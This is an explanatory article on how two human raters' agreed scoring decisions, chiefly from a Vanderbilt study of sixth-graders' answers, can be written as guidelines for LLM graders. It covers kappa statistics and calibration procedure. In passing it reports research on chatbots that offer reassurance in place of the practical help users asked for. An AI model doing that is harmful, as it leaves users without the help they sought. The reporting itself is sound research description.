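# Turning human raters' agreed scoring decisions into written guidelines for LLM graders

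## What are rubrics, rater agreement and LLM graders?

A rubric is a written set of criteria that says what an answer must contain to earn each score. Teachers, examination boards and education researchers use rubrics for answers that have no single correct wording, such as a pupil's explanation of an experiment. To check that a rubric works, two people, called raters, often apply it to the same answers without conferring. They then compare their scores, discuss the answers they scored differently, and decide how to score such answers in future.

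Since 2023, a growing number of researchers have used a large language model (LLM) to score answers. An LLM is a program trained on huge amounts of text that produces new text in response to a written input, the prompt. A model prompted to assign scores is an LLM grader. Someone pastes the rubric into the prompt, but the rubric doesn't include the raters' conversation. What the two raters agreed on can affect the model's scores only if someone adds it to the prompt too, for instance as a guideline, an instruction that the model must follow on every answer.

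### Morgan's two schoolyards

The clearest published case is *CoTAL* (Cohn, T S and colleagues, 2025), from Vanderbilt University. *CoTAL* used OpenAI's GPT-4 to score the answers of sixth-graders, aged 11 and 12, at a public middle school in the southeastern United States. Their three-week unit covered how much rainwater soaks into a surface, how much runs off, and how to redesign a schoolyard to reduce runoff within limits on cost and accessibility.

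In one assessment, the Engineering Task, a fictional student called Morgan has made two schoolyard designs and tested each one. Pupils see the inputs to each test, such as rainfall, and the results, such as cost and runoff. They must say whether Morgan can tell from these tests which design is better, and explain why or why not. She can't, because she used a different amount of rainfall in each test, so a difference in runoff could come from the design or from the rain. The question is based on the idea of a fair test, in which the conditions are the same for both designs.

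Each answer gets a single score from 0 to 4:

| Score | What the pupil's answer shows |
|---|---|
| 4 | Morgan cannot compare the designs because she used different rainfall values, and this makes the runoff comparison unfair |
| 3 | Morgan cannot compare the designs because she used different rainfall values |
| 2 | Morgan cannot compare the designs because both tests violate design constraints; the pupil understands constraints but not the need for a fair test |
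| 1 | Morgan cannot compare the designs; the pupil gives no reasoning |
| 0 | "Yes", Morgan can compare the designs fairly |

One pupil answered yes because the second design was cheaper and had less runoff. That answer earns 0, even if the point about cost and runoff is sensible. The wording in the researchers' grading prompt allows more answers to earn the top score of 4 than the short version in the table does. A pupil need not use the word "fair" and can instead call the tests uneven, inconsistent or impossible to compare. Of the 161 pupils, 101 scored 0.

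### Why two careful people disagree

McHugh's 2012 guide to rater agreement for medical researchers contrasts recording whether a patient survived, which causes little trouble, with judging how red the skin is around a wound, which is harder. The Engineering Task requires both kinds of judgement. Telling a "yes" from a "no" is easy, but telling a 1 from a 2 is harder, and the two raters, both study authors, disagreed about some answers. Some pupils showed a general grasp of design constraints but named no particular one. The rubric doesn't specify whether that is enough for 2 points, but the raters eventually agreed that it was. Disagreements like this, which recur across answers because two people read the same rubric differently, are sticking points.

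Raters can also disagree because a pupil's answer is ambiguous. Suppose an eleven-year-old writes, "No, because the rain was different so it doesn't work." The answer mentions the rainfall, so it scores at least 3. A charitable rater might also take "doesn't work" to mean that the comparison is unfair. A teacher whom Cohn and colleagues interviewed described the temptation to read this way when grading familiar pupils: "I know, they meant that, even though they didn't say it." A rater who does so will give a different score from one who credits only the words on the page, even if both are careful.

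One person's ratings can also be inconsistent. McHugh cites a study of bone-density X-rays in which the reliability of a single reader's repeated measurements ranged from 0.15 to 0.90.

### Cohen's kappa

The plainest measure of agreement is the share of answers to which both raters gave the same score. Its weakness is that some matches would occur even if nobody read the answers. In 1960 the statistician Jacob Cohen proposed a correction, now known as Cohen's kappa:

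κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the proportion of answers on which the raters agree. Pe is the proportion on which they would agree by chance if each rater gave out scores at the same overall rates but assigned them at random. The top of the fraction is the agreement beyond chance, and the bottom is the most that was possible beyond chance. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it is no better than chance, and negative when it is worse.

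In an invented example, Ana and Ben each decide whether 50 answers earn a single point. Both award it on 20 answers and both deny it on 20. Ana alone awards it on 6, and Ben alone on 4. They agree on 40 of the 50, so Po is 0.80. Ana awards the point to 26 answers (52%) and Ben to 24 (48%). By chance, both would award it 0.52 × 0.48 = 0.2496 of the time, and both would deny it 0.48 × 0.52 = 0.2496 of the time, so Pe is 0.4992. Kappa is then 0.3008 / 0.5008, or about 0.60.

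If the question were much harder, Ana and Ben might both award the point on only 2 answers and both deny it on 38. Their ten disagreements are unchanged, so Po is still 0.80. But Ana now awards the point on just 8 answers (16%) and Ben on 6 (12%), and two raters who deny the point on nearly every answer will agree most of the time by chance. Pe therefore rises to 0.16 × 0.12 + 0.84 × 0.88 = 0.7584, and kappa falls to 0.0416 / 0.2416, or about 0.17.

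| Invented data, 50 answers | About half earn the point | Few earn the point |
|---|---|---|
| Both award | 20 | 2 |
| Both deny | 20 | 38 |
| Only Ana awards | 6 | 6 |
| Only Ben awards | 4 | 4 |
| Observed agreement (Po) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Chance agreement (Pe) | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.17 |

Raters can agree often and still have a low kappa, which statisticians call a paradox. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, constructed cases in which the same 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70 or 0.32, depending on how evenly the two outcomes occur. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, reported an extreme case from real data. Three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials by whether they had randomised individuals or whole communities. Almost all had randomised individuals. Observed agreement was 84%, but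 kappa was 0.04.

Both papers argue that kappa makes good raters look bad, and each recommends a different statistic to replace it. They are sometimes right about kappa, but Ana and Ben's low figure reflects a real disagreement. On the hard question, at least one of them awarded the point on 12 answers, and both awarded it on only 2 of those. They plainly disagree about what earns the point, and the 80% agreement figure hides this. McHugh advises calculating both percent agreement and kappa, which seems better. She also doubts kappa's correction for chance, because it treats raters as if they guessed on every item, which trained raters seldom do.

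Researchers don't agree on a threshold for a good kappa. McHugh regards anything below 0.60 as inadequate. Cohn and colleagues required at least 0.70 before one person scored the remaining answers alone. On the Engineering Task, their two raters reached 0.84 on a random fifth of the answers.

### Quadratic weighted kappa

Ordinary kappa counts every mismatch equally. That suits a point that raters either award or deny, but on a scale from 0 to 4 it ignores how far apart the scores are. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) takes the distance into account:

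QWK = 1 − Σ w(i,j) O(i,j) / Σ w(i,j) E(i,j), where w(i,j) = (i − j)² / (N − 1)²

Here, i is one grader's score and j is the other's. O(i,j) is the proportion of answers that received that pair of scores, E(i,j) is the proportion expected by chance, and N is the number of possible scores. The sums run over all pairs. On the Engineering Task, N is 5, so a one-point difference has a weight of 1/16, a two-point difference 4/16, a three-point difference 9/16, and a four-point difference (0 against 4) 1.

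To see the effect in another example, suppose the raters have scored ten answers, two at each level from 0 to 4. One LLM grader matches them on eight answers but gives a 3 where they gave a 4, and a 4 where they gave a 3. A second grader also matches them on eight, but gives a 0 where they gave a 4, and a 4 where they gave a 0. Both graders have 80% agreement and an ordinary kappa of 0.75. Chance disagreement, the bottom sum, is also the same for both, at 0.25. The top sum is 0.0125 for the first grader, which gives a QWK of 0.95. For the second grader it is 0.2, which gives a QWK of 0.20.

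Researchers use QWK when scores have an order and a small disagreement is less serious than a large one. *Cost-efficient generative AI summarization for scalable automated essay scoring in educational assessment* (2026) gives the example of essays scored from 1 to 6, where a 5 instead of a 6 is a minor disagreement and a 1 instead of a 6 is a severe one. If only two scores are possible, QWK and ordinary kappa are equal.

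An LLM grader can have a high QWK and still make many small errors. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering*, tested four commercial models on answers from the Massachusetts state tests. In mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4 gave the official score on only 53.9% of answers. Since 97% of its scores were within one point, its QWK was still 0.808, above the 0.80 that the researchers take to indicate strong agreement. This matters because raters' agreed decisions often concern neighbouring levels. If an LLM grader gave 1 point instead of 2 whenever a pupil mentioned constraints in general terms, it would break the Vanderbilt raters' ruling each time, but QWK would give those errors the smallest weight it gives to any error.

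### What an LLM grader receives and returns

Automated scoring is much older than LLMs; Tian and colleagues trace it to a system called Project Essay Grade in 1966. For most of that time it meant building a dedicated scoring model, and in recent decades training that model on a stock of scored answers. With an LLM, somebody writes a prompt instead, and the model's internal parameters stay as they are. A full grading prompt contains:

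- The task. Cohn, Hutchins and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Prompting Approach with LLMs for Evaluating Students' Formative Assessment Responses*, told GPT-4 to take the part of a middle-school teacher evaluating answers, and set the format for its output.
- The question, with whatever context the answers depend on. For a different assessment, in which pupils hunted for errors in a picture of some computer code, the Vanderbilt researchers had to turn the picture into text.
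- The rubric.
- The guidelines, which apply to every answer.
- The scored examples.

The new answer comes next. Tian and colleagues change only this part from pupil to pupil, so that the model scores every answer against the same materials.

A scored example is an answer included in the prompt with its agreed score and, usually, the reasoning behind that score. In one example from the Engineering Task, the pupil answers no and writes that Morgan has "different inches of rainfall", which is "not equal or fair". The example then connects the first phrase to the rubric's requirement about rainfall and the second to its requirement about fairness, and ends with a score of 4. This step-by-step working is called chain-of-thought reasoning. When the examples include it, the model tends to produce similar working for each new answer, citing the pupil's words and the rubric before giving a score.

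The output is therefore a score with an explanation. If a rater disagrees with the score, the explanation helps them find the phrase or criterion where the model's reasoning went wrong. However, the explanation is generated text, and Cohn and colleagues distinguish it from an account of the model's internal workings.

Other researchers ask for a bare number, and the choice of scale can then matter. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve people and six LLMs rate the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. People and models agreed most on the 0–5 scale and least on the 0–10 scale. However, the items came from standard AI test collections, not from schoolwork with a description for each score.

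### Validation set and test set

Anyone who writes a grading prompt needs two separate sets of human-scored answers. They use the validation set to find the model's errors and correct the prompt. They keep the test set aside until the prompt is final, because a prompt revised to fix particular errors will naturally do well on the answers that revealed them.

Cohn and colleagues put 80% of the answers in a training set and kept 20% for testing. They took scored examples from the training set and used its remaining answers for validation. They kept every answer the raters had discussed out of the test set, since the prompt already reflected those discussions. This left 32 test answers for the Engineering Task. Of all pupils, 63% scored 0 and the rest were spread roughly evenly over levels 1 to 4, so a test set of that size would contain only about three answers at each of those levels, which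 is very few for checking a ruling on how to separate a 1 from a 2.

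## How do raters find and settle their disagreements?

To find their disagreements, two raters have to compare their scores answer by answer. They learn very little from comparing only their average scores, because a 1 that should be a 2 on one answer can cancel out a 2 that should be a 1 on another. One cycle of scoring, comparing and discussing is called a calibration round.

### A calibration round, step by step

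Cohn and colleagues calibrated their scoring of the Engineering Task and of two other assessments from the same unit. In the Rules Task, pupils wrote rules for how much rain a surface absorbs and how much runs off, for up to nine points. The Debugging Task was the hunt for errors in a picture of computer code. The two raters followed the same procedure each time:

1. Draw a random 20% of the answers. For the Engineering Task, that is about 32 of the 161.
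2. Score all of them separately, using the rubric.
3. Calculate Cohen's kappa from these scores.
4. Take each answer that received two different scores and trace the difference to its reason, such as a phrase in the rubric that the raters read differently.
5. Agree on a score for that answer, and record why the disagreement arose.
6. If kappa is below 0.70, draw another random sample and start again. Once kappa reaches 0.70, one rater scores the remaining answers alone.

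The sample must be random for kappa to describe the whole set. If raters chose the interesting answers instead, they would find more to discuss, but their kappa would make the rubric look worse than it is.

Kappa was 0.86 on the Rules Task, 0.74 on the Debugging Task and 0.84 on the Engineering Task. If the 32 answers sampled from the Engineering Task had the same mix of scores as the full set, the two raters would agree on about 43% of them by chance. A kappa of 0.84 would then mean that they agreed on about 91% and differed on three answers. Their quadratic weighted kappa was 0.975, almost exactly what three one-point differences would produce, so they probably never differed by more than a point.

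The number of rounds varies a good deal. Cohn and colleagues (2024) used three questions about a fictional student's diagram of rainfall, in which arrows showed where water went and how much. Kappa had to pass 0.70 on every separately scored part of a question. The question asking for two errors in the diagram took one round. The one asking what the different arrow sizes meant took two, although it was worth only one point. The one asking for two things the diagram did well took three.

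That last question was hard to score because the diagram did more than two things well, many pupils answered vaguely, and several made a correct and an incorrect statement in the same answer. One pupil wrote that the arrow represented "the amount of absorption" and arguably understood that a bigger arrow means more water. But the question asked what the diagram did well, and its absorption arrow was larger than its rainfall arrow, which showed the ground soaking up more water than had fallen. Both raters decided that such answers shouldn't get the point. The researchers later concluded that the question and its rubric both needed rewriting, which is sometimes a better response to a disagreement than another ruling.

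### Slips, hard cases and sticking points

Some differences are just slips, which need no ruling and from which the raters learn nothing about the rubric. For example, a rater might miss the word "rainfall" in a long answer to the Engineering Task and give 2 points instead of 3, then correct the score when the other rater points to the word.

Other answers are hard to score even when raters read them carefully. A pupil might write, "Yes, if she does it again with the same rain." The rubric gives a "yes" 0, but this pupil seems to have understood the fair test better than many who said no. The raters have to choose a score, and they may never see another answer like it.

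Once one answer reveals a sticking point, it will come up again in others. Cohn and colleagues give the example of a dispute over unnamed constraints. A pupil might write, "No, because neither design follows the rules for the schoolyard." A strict rater might give this 1 point, because the pupil mentions neither cost nor accessibility and could be guessing. A more generous rater might give 2, because the pupil knows that a design has to meet certain requirements. Rereading the answer won't settle the disagreement, because both raters have already read it properly.

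The two raters settled on 2 points. This seems the better reading of the rubric, which asks for an understanding of constraints and doesn't mention naming them. But raters must now decide how vague an answer can be before it shows no understanding at all, and they might disagree again over "it's not a good design".

Raters on the same task also disagreed about pupils who mention amounts of rainfall without noticing that Morgan's two tests used different amounts. One pupil wrote, "Morgan needs to check how other amounts of rainfall affect her design." This answer suggests sensible further tests but doesn't identify what was wrong with the tests she ran. After long discussion, the research team decided that an answer must identify the difference between the two tests to earn 3 points.

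With a small sample, it is hard to tell a one-off disagreement from a recurring one. Like the test set, a sample of 32 contains only about three answers at each level from 1 to 4. A problem that appears once in the sample could easily appear four more times in the other 129 answers. Raters are therefore wise to record the reason for every difference that isn't a careless mistake and look for the same reason in the next sample, though a pair that passes in its first round doesn't get to make this check.

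### Other ways to settle a difference

The Vanderbilt raters discussed every difference. This is practical with 32 answers but slow with thousands, and other researchers discuss only the larger gaps. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, Ariel and Laban (2026) studied chatbots that offer comfort when the user has asked for practical help. They scored 4,134 chatbot responses on three scales from 0 to 3. The scales measured how far the response had advanced the user's goal, whether it had dealt with any obstacle that made the goal unrealistic, and how far reassurance had taken the place of help.

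Their annotation manual begins with a calibration round of ten responses. The raters compare scores, discuss gaps of two points or more, settle recurring ambiguities, and check whether one rater is consistently harsher. During the main scoring, they may not discuss scores until both have finished, because conferring would invalidate the agreement figures. They must also write a short justification for every score of 0 or 3.

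A gap of two points or more on any scale then triggers adjudication. Each rater rereads the description of what a good response must contain, and they exchange scores and justifications. They then agree on a final score and write down the rationale. The final score can be either of the original two or a third value, which is sensible because two raters who gave 1 and 3 may each have overlooked something. The raters don't adjudicate one-point gaps, but they track them in case they form a pattern.

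The two-point trigger saves time, but it would suit the Engineering Task badly. Raters who disagree about whether a pupil must name a constraint differ by only one point, giving 1 or 2, so their dispute would never reach adjudication. If the estimate above is right, and the Vanderbilt raters differed by one point on three answers, the trigger would have given them nothing to discuss. On a short scale where each level has its own description, most useful disagreements are one-point gaps. A team with too many answers to discuss them all could still sort these gaps by cause and discuss one example of each.

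In *Evaluating GPT- and Reasoning-based Large Language Models on Physics Olympiad Problems* (Tschisgale, Maus and colleagues, 2025), a graduate student in physics scored all 600 solutions that language models had produced to six competition problems. An experienced physics teacher independently scored 60 of them, ten for each problem. The average gap between the two raters ranged from 4.5% of the maximum score, on a problem about pulling a sled, to 15.2%, on one about a helicopter on Mars. The helicopter problem was worth ten points, so the raters differed by about a point and a half on average.

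They discussed the notable differences until they agreed. The student then reviewed the other 540 solutions and revised the scores to fit their decisions. Any team that makes a late ruling should also review its earlier scores, or the same answer will earn different scores depending on when it was read. However, the agreement figures that Tschisgale and colleagues give are for the scores before the student's revision, so they don't show how closely the revised scores match what the teacher would have given. If the teacher had scored another 60 solutions without seeing the student's revised scores, comparing the two sets would have shown this.

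Large testing programmes can't let every pair of raters negotiate, because hundreds of people may be scoring answers to the same question. Instead, a small group makes the scoring decisions beforehand, in a process often called range-finding. The Texas Education Agency, for example, holds "anchor approval meetings", where educators apply the rubric to answers from a trial of the question. They choose anchor responses, which are answers that clearly illustrate each score, then agree on scores for them and discuss the reasons. These decisions set the boundaries between one score and the next.

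The other raters learn these boundaries from examples. *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (ETS, 2021; also published as a research report by McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Educational Testing Service, a large American testing organisation, trains and checks its raters. Raters study answers that experts have scored by consensus, including unusual ones, and must pass a qualifying test before they start. While they work, the programme can include more answers with known scores to check their accuracy. Scoring leaders, who are experienced raters, also rescore some of the answers and compare the results.

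If two ratings of an answer are too far apart, ETS recommends collecting another rating instead of asking the two raters to talk. Each programme decides in advance how to use the extra rating, and some let a scoring leader's rating replace the others. In one of the guide's case studies, if a person's rating and a scoring program's rating differ by more than one point, a second person rates the answer and the pupil gets the average of all three. This is fairer to the pupil than leaving the score to whichever rater argues better, but an average doesn't explain why the raters disagreed. If one rater gives 1 and two give 2 because they disagree about unnamed constraints, the average of 1.67 doesn't help the next rater score such an answer.

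The discussion is therefore more useful than the final score to someone writing guidelines for an LLM grader. The testing programmes are still a good comparison because most of their raters, like an LLM grader, took no part in the discussion and depend on what the experts chose to pass on.

### What agreement after discussion can prove

Raters who discuss every difference until they agree will end up with the same score on every answer, so their kappa will be 1 even if the rubric is very bad. Their agreement is a decision about how to score, and it provides no independent evidence that two people using the rubric would reach the same scores. To test that, the raters need the scores they gave before the discussion.

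Discussion can, however, raise kappa on the next sample. If two raters agree more when they separately score new answers after making their rulings, this is some evidence that the rulings work on answers they haven't discussed, which is why repeating the rounds is valuable. But the raters never test the final round's rulings this way, because one person then scores everything else. The 2024 question about errors in the diagram passed in a single round, during which one issue caused several disagreements. The raters had no second sample to check whether they would both apply their decision on that issue in the same way.

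One rater may also defer to the other. A graduate student may give way to an experienced teacher, or a tired rater to a stubborn one, and both cases will be recorded as consensus. The more experienced rater may well be right, but the ruling still reflects only one person's judgment. Raters can check for this easily by keeping their original scores and counting whose score prevailed. If one rater's score prevailed in 18 of 20 disputes, they should at least ask why. The descriptions of scoring in the two Vanderbilt papers and the physics study include no such count.

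People who took no part in the discussion provide a better test. Ariel and Laban acknowledge that two authors who developed a rubric together will "agree highly almost by construction", so they recruited two outsiders through Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants, and gave them the scoring criteria, worked examples and a comprehension check. The materials came from a manual that lists errors found during calibration, such as treating "talk to your doctor" as practical advice when the response offers nothing else. On 191 responses, the outsiders' weighted kappa was between 0.79 and 0.89 with each other on the three scales, and between 0.82 and 0.90 with the authors. The written materials evidently contained most of what the authors had worked out between them. The Vanderbilt raters were also authors of their study, and a similar test would show how much of their agreement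 depended on having discussed the scoring together.

### How much disagreement a kappa of 0.70 allows

The Vanderbilt threshold of 0.70 is, according to ETS, a common minimum for the reliability of human raters. On the Engineering Task, with its particular mix of scores, a kappa of 0.70 would leave quite a lot unsettled:

| Estimates for the Engineering Task | Kappa of 0.70 | Kappa of 0.84 |
|---|---|---|
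| Answers on which the raters agree | 83% | 91% |
| Differences in a sample of 32 | 5 or 6 | 3 |
| Differences to expect in the other 129 answers | 22 | 12 |

The last row assumes that the discussion changed nothing, so the true numbers are probably lower. But even 12 is a lot here, because most pupils scored 0, which raters can easily agree on, so the differences must fall mainly among the few answers that needed careful judgement. Since only one person scored those 129 answers, nobody can tell which ones a second rater would have scored differently. If an LLM grader's score differs from the human score on such an answer, it may match the score the other rater would have given.

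A pair of raters can also pass by luck. If their true kappa is 0.65 and they learn nothing from their discussions, then with samples of 32 and the same mix of scores, they would still reach 0.70 in more than a third of rounds, and would pass within three rounds about three-quarters of the time. Raters who keep drawing samples until they pass should report how many they drew and the kappa for each. Better still, they could score one more sample after passing.

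Ariel and Laban reported a weighted kappa of 0.756 on their scale for misplaced reassurance across all 4,134 responses, above their target of 0.70. Even so, the two raters often disagreed about failures, which the scale defines as a score of 2 or 3. At least one rater gave a failing score to 15.5% of responses, but both did so for only 7.2%, less than half as many. The researchers averaged the two scores, which gave a failure rate of 7.8%. Counting every failure that either rater saw would have doubled that rate but left the ranking of the chatbots much the same.

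Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the scores are right, since two raters can share a misreading. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* argues that agreement statistics can't establish the amount or type of inaccuracy, and that the usual thresholds may allow more than is acceptable for a test. Someone outside the pair has to look for such errors. In the 2024 study by Cohn and colleagues, the lead author, who had neither written the rubric nor scored the answers, reviewed 22 cases in which GPT-4 and the human rater disagreed, and sided with GPT-4 in three. The human scores held up well, but the review covered only disagreements, so it could not have found a mistake that the rater and GPT-4 had both made.

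## How does an agreed decision become a written guideline?

After a calibration round, two raters might write down that answer 47 gets 2 points instead of 1. This settles answer 47 but doesn't help anyone score answer 48, because the note leaves out what earned the extra point. The raters can manage without that detail because they remember the conversation, but an LLM grader needs an instruction that covers answers nobody has read yet.

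Kim, Islamaj and colleagues (2025), in *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators*, describe the same problem in biomedicine, where trained people mark disease names in article abstracts. New recruits practise on sample texts and remember the corrections they receive, but a model has only its written instructions. The researchers argue that if people need training before they can follow a set of guidelines, the guidelines are missing something. This slightly overstates the guidelines' faults, since some training is just practice, but it's a sensible assumption when writing for a model.

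### What a guideline has to contain

The raters first have to work out which feature of the answer decided its score. One way is to change the answer slightly and ask whether they would still give it the same score. For example, one pupil fell short of 3 points by suggesting that Morgan test "other amounts of rainfall". Adding "because her two tests had different amounts" would have raised the score, but adding a figure in inches wouldn't have. So the deciding feature is whether the answer mentions the difference between the tests. Under a guideline that rewarded any mention of rainfall, this answer would score too high.

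A full guideline needs several other parts. In the table, the ruling and the last answer come from the Vanderbilt study, and the rest is an illustration.

| Part | The rainfall ruling as a guideline |
|---|---|
| Deciding feature | The pupil points out that the two tests used different amounts of rain |
| Scope | Answers to the Engineering Task; decides whether an answer can earn 3 points or more |
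| What does not matter | Spelling, exact figures, or whether the pupil writes "rain", "rainfall" or "water" |
| Boundary | Mentioning amounts of rain or suggesting more tests is not enough |
| Exception | An answer of "yes" still scores 0 |
| Example that qualifies | "No, it rained more in the second test." |
| Example that does not | "Morgan needs to check how other amounts of rainfall affect her design." |

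It's easy to forget to write down what doesn't affect the score, because raters who agree that spelling is irrelevant will never discuss it. It's also easy to forget the exception. Without it, a literal reader could give 3 points to a pupil who writes "Yes, but it rained more in the second test", because that answer has the deciding feature.

Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026), in *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, build the exception into a fixed form: IF, THEN, EXCEPT. They also worked on disease names, and their models often skipped conditions that appeared in a list, as in "patients with anemia, lymphadenopathy and rash". In plain words, the new rule was:

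- IF a condition appears in a list describing a patient or a syndrome,
- THEN mark every condition in the list,
- EXCEPT general terms such as "symptoms".

The full guideline leaves phrases like "breast and ovarian cancer" to a separate rule and ends with a note that it changes only one category of disease name. A language model drafted the rules in this study, but the form would suit human drafters just as well. The researchers required an exception because a model corrected for skipping listed conditions might start marking everything in a list. They also required abstract wording because a rule about the word "rash" wouldn't help with "fever".

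It is worth adding a line to each guideline that says which cases it covers, because a revision that helps one category can damage another. In the 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, an expert revised the guidelines with the help of a model's report on the errors. The F1 score of OpenAI's GPT-4o then rose from 0.22 to 0.51 on disease names that modify another noun, such as "APC" in "APC gene", but fell from 0.42 to 0.07 on phrases that combine several diseases. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and drops for both missed and wrongly marked names. There were probably few of the combined phrases, so some of the fall may be chance.

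### Rubric line, guideline or scored example

Cohn and colleagues, whose full prompts are in the paper's online supplementary materials, wrote the raters' decisions into three different parts of the prompt.

| | Clarified rubric line | Guideline | Scored example |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the Vanderbilt prompts | For 4 points, a pupil need not use the word "fair" | The order in which pupils list their three rules does not affect the score | An answer with "different inches of rainfall" that is "not equal or fair", scored 4 |
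| Suits a decision about | One score | Many scores at once | How much is enough |
| Main weakness | Has no effect when the same issue arises at another score | Often relies on words, such as "general", that people read differently | The model may copy a detail that had nothing to do with the score |

The clarification about "fair" belongs in the rubric because it affects only the line between 3 and 4 points. The decision about order comes from the Rules Task, where the three rules cover rainfall below, equal to and above what the ground can absorb. Their order is irrelevant to all nine of the points that pupils can earn. To put this in the rubric, someone would have to repeat it nine times. As a guideline, it takes one sentence. (The prompts themselves call the guidelines "rules"; the paper uses the other word to avoid confusion with the pupils' rules.)

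A decision can also go in more than one place. The research team used both the rubric and the guidelines to distinguish mentioning rainfall from noticing the different amounts.

The scored examples are either answers that both raters scored alike or sticking points. The reasoning in an example can cite a guideline as well as the rubric. For the order ruling, it might read, "The pupil gives the 'greater than' rule first. The guidelines state that order does not affect the score. The pupil earns the point." The prompt for the Engineering Task needs at least one example of each score. For a task with separate points, Cohn and colleagues recommend including, for each point, at least one answer that earns it and one that doesn't.

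In their 2024 study, the Vanderbilt researchers had relied more on examples. When GPT-4 made mistakes on the validation set, they added several of those answers to the prompt, with corrected reasoning. They found that with many examples or overly detailed reasoning, the model "tended to overfit", meaning it followed the examples too closely and scored new answers badly. For *CoTAL* they therefore added only one such answer, aimed at the most persistent error, and wrote a list of guidelines for the model to always follow.

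The ruling on order shows why a list helps. Pupils can arrange three rules in six orders. Even with an example of each, the model would have to infer that order was irrelevant, and it might instead infer that something else the six answers had in common mattered. A single sentence saying that order doesn't matter removes the need for both the six examples and the inference. However, the researchers introduced the list and cut back the examples in the same study, and they compared the result only with a prompt that had neither, so their scores don't show how much the list itself contributed.

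### Rules and precedents

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which compares legal reasoning with methods for training AI, points out that a legal precedent contains both a rule for later cases, called the holding, and the facts of a case, which show that rule in use. In a scored example with reasoning, the pupil's answer supplies the facts and the reasoning supplies something like a holding.

An example without the reasoning behind its score can support several rules. If a prompt contains only the answer "No, because neither design follows the rules for the schoolyard" and a score of 2, a model could infer that any "no" with a reason earns 2 points, that the word "rules" earns 2 points, or that the pupil has to criticise both designs. Only an instruction can rule these out. An instruction can also cover cases that have no example yet and set priorities, such as scoring a "yes" 0 whatever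 else the pupil writes.

Raters may not agree on what the words in an instruction mean. "A general understanding of constraints" could describe many answers, and adding more adjectives won't make it much clearer. Two example answers, one that just meets the standard and one that just misses it, will show where the boundary is. Real answers also contain the spelling, half-finished sentences and odd comparisons of eleven-year-olds, which a tidy instruction doesn't prepare anyone for.

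*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) compared making decisions from rules with making them from past cases, using both people and LLMs. One task was to decide whether to keep or remove comments in three Reddit communities. The other was to rate the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5, as two particular groups of people would. Some participants worked from existing rules and guidelines. Others saw the 15 past cases most similar to the new one and marked each as a precedent or as inapplicable because of a critical difference. The decisions in the chosen precedents then determined the result.

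Past cases gave more accurate decisions than rules in four of the five groups, by 16 to 23 percentage points for people and 21 to 33 for LLMs. These are big differences, but the rules were existing, general ones that nobody had written to settle particular disputes. A guideline drafted from a ruling on a hard case would be harder to outperform. The 15 cases also changed with every new decision, whereas the scored examples in the Vanderbilt prompts stay the same for every pupil.

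For grading, it matters more that the same four groups benefited from relevant cases only when they had to follow them. The researchers also asked participants for their own final decision after reviewing the cases, without holding them to the precedents they had chosen. In those four groups, these free decisions showed no statistically significant gain in accuracy over decisions based on rules. The fifth group showed the opposite pattern, with a gain only when people could decide freely.

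A scored example in a prompt is more like a precedent that someone may consult than one they must follow. It would be sensible to add a guideline that a new answer must get the same score as an example if it shares the example's deciding feature. Chen and Zhang didn't test non-binding precedents with LLMs, because the full set of cases wouldn't fit in the prompt, so this is an extrapolation from people.

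Models can also respond differently to examples. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) reports preliminary tests in which Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1 marked passages in a text. Both did worse when the researchers removed the detailed guidelines from the prompt. Adding five examples improved Llama's results but worsened DeepSeek's. This is limited evidence from models that are now old, but it favours writing the guideline first and then checking whether examples help the model being used.

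### How a codebook entry is built

Researchers who sort texts into categories record their agreed decisions in a codebook. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, wrote one to classify mistakes by AI agents that write and test engineering software. They examined 249 runs in which an agent submitted incorrect code, to find out what had gone wrong with the agent's own checks. Three LLMs acted as judges, using the same codebook.

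Each entry has an identifier, a name, a description, application criteria, exclusion criteria and illustrative examples. One of the six main categories is "unverified post-test modification", in which an agent changes its code after testing it. An invented version of the entry shows how the fields divide the work:

| Field | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Identifier and name | PM: unverified post-test modification |
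| Description | The agent changes its code after its last test and submits the new version unchecked |
| Application criteria | The change could affect the results of the calculation |
| Exclusion criteria | The agent changes only a comment, or tests the code again before submitting it |
| Examples | Applies: the agent rewrites a formula and submits. Does not apply: the agent corrects a spelling mistake in a comment and submits. |

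The application and exclusion criteria cover the same ground as the boundary and exceptions of a guideline. Separate fields help because a blank box for exclusions reminds the writer to think of some. The entries serve as rubric lines. Hamdi and colleagues also gave the judges instructions that apply to every category, and these serve as guidelines. For instance, judges must distinguish tests that an agent planned from tests it ran, and must ignore a weakness that the agent fixed before submitting.

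The codebook has two codes besides its six main categories. Judges use NV for runs with no visible checking, and they can't combine it with any of the main categories. They use OTHER for a failure that they can identify but that no category covers, and they must explain what is missing. While developing the codebook, the researchers reviewed these cases alongside the original runs and revised the definitions, criteria and examples. They also looked at cases where two trial judges disagreed, which helped them clarify the boundaries between categories.

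The Engineering Task has no equivalent of OTHER. Every answer must get a score from 0 to 4, so a model given "Yes, if she does it again with the same rain" will pick a score, and the teacher may never learn that the rubric fitted the answer badly. A grading prompt could let the model give a provisional score and flag the answer for a person to review, with a sentence on what the rubric and guidelines don't cover. The raters would need to track how often the model flagged answers, since flagging half the class's answers wouldn't save much time.

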